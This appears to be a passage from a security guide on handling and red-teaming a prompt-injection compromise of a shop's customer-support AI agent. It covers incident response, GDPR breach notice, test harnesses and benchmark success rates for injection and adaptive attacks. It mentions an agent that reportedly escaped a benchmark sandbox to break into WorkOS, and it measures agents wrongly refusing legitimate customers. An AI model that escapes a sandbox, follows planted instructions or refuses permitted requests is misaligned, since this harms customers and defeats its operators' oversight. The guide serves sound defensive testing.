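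### Cut off access and recover

Once staff have good reason to suspect a compromise, the order of their actions matters:

1. Suspend the agent. A member of staff marks it as suspended in the policy decision point, which then refuses all its tool requests. This works even if the model keeps following the attacker. Staff on duty should have the authority to do it without waiting for a manager.

2. Revoke the agent's tokens and those it passed on. The refund agent may hold a token that it received with the support agent's last request, and that token can outlive the original. The software that issues tokens therefore has to record which token led to which. Staff should also replace the stored keys for the CRM, email and courier, then confirm that the old ones no longer work.

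3. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the agent's log, the CRM's log, the affected conversations and the agent's saved notes before anyone starts repairs. They also record which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running, and stop any automatic deletion.

4. Remove planted text from records and memory. Staff search for every copy of the text and move it to a store that the agent cannot read, so that investigators still have it. They also reverse the attacker's changes, such as a new email address on an account.

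5. Establish whose data the attacker read. If the log shows 120 records and the fields returned from each, the shop knows which customers to consider. Without that log, it may be unable to rule out any of the 200,000.

6. Restore access in stages. The shop first closes the attacker's way in and issues new credentials. It can then restore order lookup for signed-in customers, and add small refunds after a week without unexplained alerts.

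The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so staff can restore one known to be good. This works well for instructions and tools but less well for memory. If the shop restored Monday's copy of the saved notes, it would lose every genuine note written since then and keep any text planted on Sunday. Searching for the planted text takes longer but loses fewer genuine notes.

Staff may want a language model to help them read the logs, but the logs will contain attack text that some commercial models refuse to process. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into such refusals during an investigation and switched to GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data in-house. A shop that plans to rely on a model for this work should check beforehand that the model won't refuse.

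### Serve customers in the meantime

The general agent has no connection to the CRM, so it can keep answering the 800 daily questions that don't concern an account. If the attacker may have run code on the server that both agents share, the shop has to take the general agent offline too.

The other 1,200 conversations are harder to cover because they would need about 16 extra staff for the day. An ordinary web page that shows signed-in customers their order status could handle many of them without a model. If it handled half, the shop would still need about eight extra staff. Refund requests can wait in a queue as long as the shop records when each one arrived, so that nobody misses a deadline because of the outage.

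Staff should use their own CRM accounts and keep applying the usual identity checks, because an attacker who has some customers' order details would sound convincing on the phone.

### Tell the authority and the customers

If customer data is stolen, a company may have to report the theft under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33, in the regulation's *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the company to inform the people affected, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains. Failing to give a required notice can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever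 is higher.

If the 120 records contained only delivery dates and prices, the shop might reasonably conclude that the risk was not high. That would be harder to argue if they included home addresses, and if they included passwords or full card numbers, the shop would almost certainly have to tell every affected customer. The shop may choose to warn people in less serious cases too, because a fraudster who knows even an order number sounds more genuine.

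Regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly first, but it must start promptly. If an alert goes off at 16:00 on Friday and staff confirm at 18:00 that the agent read other customers' records, the 72 hours end at 18:00 on Monday. Someone therefore has to be available over the weekend to prepare the notice.

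The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, and give a contact for questions. Where possible, it should include the approximate numbers of people and records affected. The company can send missing details later, which is useful because early accounts of a breach can be wrong, as Salesloft's was after the Drift theft. The company must also document every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

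The EU may relax these rules. A proposal in the Digital Omnibus package would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when the risk is high (Clifford Chance, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, arguing that they would reduce paperwork without weakening people's protection (EDPB and EDPS, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), which stresses that the current law still applies. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For now, a company covered by the GDPR should plan for 72 hours.

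When a vendor runs the agent for the shop, the shop still answers to the authority and to its customers. Under the GDPR, the shop is the *controller* because it decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is a *processor*. The vendor must tell the shop about a breach "without undue delay", but Article 33 sets no limit in hours. The shop's own 72-hour deadline normally starts when the vendor tells it. The contract should therefore set a limit for the vendor, such as 24 hours, and require it to hand over the logs. Without the logs, the shop might be unable to tell customers what the attacker read, even if it meets its own deadline.

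## Test whether the protections hold

The shop can attack a copy of its own system to find many of the gaps in its protections before an attacker does. The copy runs the same software with invented customers and has no connection to the live CRM or the payment provider. That isolation is worth checking too, because the agent that broke into WorkOS had reportedly escaped from a benchmark test.

### Replace the model with a test program

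Testing the complete agent can hide a missing check, because the model may refuse a tester's request for another customer's order even though the software would have returned it. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to expose this problem.

The shop should therefore start by assuming that an attacker has full control of the model. A small test program takes the model's place and sends tool requests directly. It needs no attack text because there is no model to manipulate. The program signs in as test customer 48213 and tries everything the tools might accept, including requests for other customers' orders, negative amounts and two simultaneous refunds. Every other test customer's record contains a unique marker, such as an invented street name, so the shop can search all results and outgoing messages for these markers.

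The table gives pass conditions for the protections described so far. The figures are illustrative.

| Protection | What the test program tries | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number from the session | Every lookup, with other customers' order numbers | No sequence of tool calls returns another customer's record |
| Refund rule | Wrong, repeated and simultaneous refunds | No refund exceeds £50 or the order's total, no order is refunded twice, and the day's total stays within £2,000 |
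| Controls on outgoing data | Marked text in every field that leaves the system | The marker reaches only the customer it belongs to |
| Checks between agents | Altered requests to the refund agent | The refund agent does nothing that the customer could not have asked for |
| Limits on a stolen key | The agent's CRM key, used from another machine | The CRM refuses the connection |
| Suspension | Old tokens, after staff suspend the agent | Every system refuses the next request |
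| Logging | All of the above | The log contains every request, including refusals |

A single wrong answer is enough to fail any of these conditions. Each describes ordinary software, which should give the same answer every time, so a wrong answer points to a fault that the shop can find and repair.

Testing alone cannot show that the shop meets the "no sequence" requirement. With 20 different requests to try, there are 8,000 sequences of three. A program sending 50 requests a second would finish those 24,000 requests in eight minutes, but sequences of five would take almost four days. For longer sequences, the shop can only test a random sample. An engineer should therefore also confirm from the code that every tool returning customer data takes the customer number from the session, and that no tool can change that number. If both are true, the length of the sequence makes no difference.

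The test program should also check that an ordinary £40 refund for the kettle goes through. Otherwise, a system that refused everything would satisfy almost every line of the table.

### Attack the whole system

Some harms can occur even when the software works correctly. A customer can lie about a broken kettle, planted text can make the agent include a false login request in a reply, and a tired employee can approve a bad refund. To measure these risks, testers put the real model back and try to manipulate it through every input on the shop's list, from the chat window to old delivery notes. They need to state a goal for each attempt and check afterwards whether it was met, preferably by looking at the database or outgoing messages rather than relying on the agent's own account.

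The pass condition here has to be a rate, because a model may resist a message one time and follow it the next. The shop should set a separate rate for each kind of harm, because an average can hide differences between them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested attacks on an agent. CAISI's *Technical Blog*, first published in January 2025, describes attempts to make the agent pursue five goals, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files for ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was high for running a malicious program and low for stealing files, although either would do far more damage than a harmless email. The shop's average could likewise fall because the agent gave testers fewer apologies, even if it disclosed as many records as before.

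Whole-system tests should include the staff. If testers make the agent open an unrelated record at 14:00, the shop can check when the alert went off, when someone suspended the agent and whether the old tokens then stopped working. It is better if the people on duty don't know the day of the test in advance.

### How easily current models are steered

Developers of the leading models publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Several recent figures come from Gray Swan, an outside tester that runs public competitions to hijack AI agents. In one competition, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and more capable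 models were not consistently more resistant.

Gray Swan built a fixed benchmark from attacks in its competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. The tasks involve writing code, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen, and the attacker's goals include stealing data and making payments. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across the scenarios. The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September.

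| Model | Attacks in the set | Safeguards during the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | General misuse filters, but none specific to prompt injection | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | General misuse filters, but none specific to prompt injection | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | Whatever Google's public service applied | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | OpenAI's safeguards switched on | 8.5% |
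| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not stated | 27.0% |

These results don't give buyers a reliable ranking of the two companies' models, because the companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model tend to make it look worse than the others. Its filters sent 23% of Fable 5.1's test runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 1.0% is a combined result for both models. Comparing a company's new model with its previous one is somewhat more reliable, and both companies improved a lot.

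The table's only figure for Google comes from a competitor's report and covers one of Google's smaller models. That model had the lowest rate of the models in the comparison that were not the competitor's own. Most of those models had rates between 24% and 53%.

A support agent most resembles the benchmark's tool-calling scenarios, in which no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. However, the benchmark tests planted text with an honest user, and a shop's users may be the attackers. When OpenAI tested that case, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Its resistance to planted text was 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for the comparison model. These tests used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to train Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

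Astra also made mistakes in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, although every task could be completed safely. It disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of tests. Instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of improper disclosure barely changed, at 4.5%. This is another reason to put limits on data in the shop's software.

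### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks that people have already found. Developers can train a model on similar attacks or adjust a filter until it catches them, which raises the score even if a slightly different attack would still work. A real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack.

CAISI measured the difference in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, using the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. This model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to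 know much about a particular company's system.

Defences added to a model have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found success rates near zero.

The model in CAISI's test is now old, but the pattern continues. Anthropic reports two rounds of tests in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the attacker longer and on more varied attacks for the later round. The filter in the last column checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

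| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Each column ranks the models differently. Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 in the first column but worse against the stronger attacker, so a company that relied on the first column would have chosen the weaker model against that attacker. These rates probably overstate the danger to a real deployment, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and notes that real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually don't know the target system. CAISI avoided this problem by setting tasks aside for testing, and still saw a very large rise.

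The shop therefore needs someone to attack its agent who knows its defences and has time to adapt. Anthropic finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. If the shop can afford specialists only briefly, they could start with attacks that worked on highly resistant models. In the competition that CAISI analysed, such attacks often worked on less resistant models too, but attacks that worked on weak models did not transfer to more resistant ones.

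### Tests set in customer service

Most of these figures come from coding and office work. Two research benchmarks are closer to a support agent's job.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on sales and service tasks in a realistic CRM, with both business and consumer customers. Some requests ask for information that the agent should not disclose, and the agent has to recognise the risk and refuse. The leading models of early 2025 showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it. Adding such instructions helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. Even without those instructions, the agents completed only about 58% of ordinary tasks when they received everything in one message and about 35% when they had to ask the customer questions.

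Newer models would probably score higher on both measures. The conflict between the two is still worth testing for, because an agent told to protect customers' data may also refuse to tell a customer when their own parcel will arrive.

CRMArena-Pro tests whether an agent notices a request it should refuse. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash and colleagues, 2025) adds a customer who tries to get round the refusal. It adapts Yao and colleagues' τ-bench by running an agent without the company's policy to find which requests would violate that policy. Twenty of the 50 airline tasks contained such a request. In the adapted version, τ-break, the attacker succeeds if the agent grants one of them. An automated attacker that planned its persuasion around the airline's policy did better than generic tricks such as emotional appeals. Simple defences helped but did not solve the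 problem.

With only twenty tasks, each one moves the success rate by five percentage points. But the design is easy to copy. The shop can list requests that its policy forbids, such as a refund on a kettle bought two years ago, and have testers who know the policy try to get each one granted.

A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, covers airlines, shops and telephone companies. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses it to test agents on a mix of tasks they must complete and tasks they must refuse. An agent passes only if the database ends up correct and the conversation meets stated conditions. In the telephone tasks, only the customer can carry out some steps, so the agent has to guide the customer through them in the right order. The customers in these tests are not trying to manipulate the agent, so the tests complement τ-break but do not replace it.

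### What a clean result allows

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get an improper refund and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

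An agent against which 1% of attempts succeed would still pass this test about one time in 20. If the shop faced 50 attempts a day, that would mean one success every two days. The loss would be small if each success cost £40, but serious if each exposed a customer's records.

As a rule of thumb, if *n* attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that 50 attempts a day would produce at most one success a month, or one in 1,500, the shop would need about 4,500 attempts without a success. A single success among 300 attempts raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to published tests, so an agent that resisted attack on all 20 of τ-break's airline tasks could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%.

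The attempts also have to be independent, and repeats of one message are not. If testers sent ten messages 30 times each, and each message always had the same result, they would have only ten observations. If none of the ten succeeded, the true success rate could still be 26%. Real repeats fall between this case and full independence. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average rate of at least one success was 80%, up from 57% for a single attempt. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the figure would have been almost 100%, so some of the attacks must have kept failing. Testers should report the number of different attacks as well as the number of attempts.

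Even 4,500 independent attempts support a conclusion only about attacks like the ones tried. The calculation treats the test as a random sample of what the agent will face, but attackers choose their messages and will choose ones the testers missed. CAISI could have repeated the standard attack thousands of times and measured its 11% success rate very precisely without learning anything about the attack that reached 81%.

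The shop should therefore use these statistics only for failures that its software can't prevent and that the shop can occasionally accept, such as false claims about kettles and misleading replies.

### Count the customers wrongly refused

A shop can reduce the success rate of every attack by making its agent refuse more requests, so each test should also include legitimate requests, ideally ones that closely resemble forbidden ones. For example, a customer who asks about a present sent to a friend's address is entitled to an answer, even though the parcel is in someone else's name. A customer who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it may set off a filter for planted instructions, but the shop wants its agent to help that customer.

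Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 8 of 400 legitimate test requests, or 2%. With a sample that size, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Across the shop's 1,200 daily account conversations, the agent would wrongly refuse 12 to 48 customers a day, and helping them would take staff two to eight hours at ten minutes each. The shop should decide what rate it will accept before it sees the results, because afterward it may be tempted to excuse however many wrongful refusals the new filter causes.

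The log should record whether the refund rule, the identity check, the model or a filter caused each refusal, because the total alone won't show what to change. If most wrong refusals come from the £50 limit, for example, a different model won't help. Test customers also tend to be more patient than real ones, so the shop should review a sample of live conversations that ended in a refusal or that the customer abandoned.

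### Retest after each change

Test results apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor ten weeks later, on 9 November. A shop that upgraded to each new model but tested only once a year would spend most of the year relying on results for a model it no longer used.

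After changing the model, the shop should repeat both the attack tests and the legitimate requests, because either rate can rise or fall. The tests that run without the model should give the same results as before, but they take minutes, so the shop may as well run them after every change. A new tool needs more care, because the shop has to test it in sequence with all the others to catch dangerous combinations. A new permission can invalidate an earlier result without any visible change to the agent. If someone gives the CRM account access to another table, the test program should check what every tool can now return.

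The system can also change without the shop doing anything. In the tests with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filters redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A kettle shop would rarely trigger filters meant for hacking requests, but its testers should still record which model produced each answer. Default settings can change too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier results for Claude models "without thinking" came from runs that used extended reasoning, because the default had changed for newer models.

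The shop should permanently keep every successful attack and rerun them all after each change. OpenAI does the same with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Rerunning old attacks is a quick way to find out whether an old vulnerability has returned, but a poor guide to how a new attacker would fare. The shop therefore still needs people to look for new attacks, at least whenever the model changes or the agent gains a tool that can spend money or send data out.
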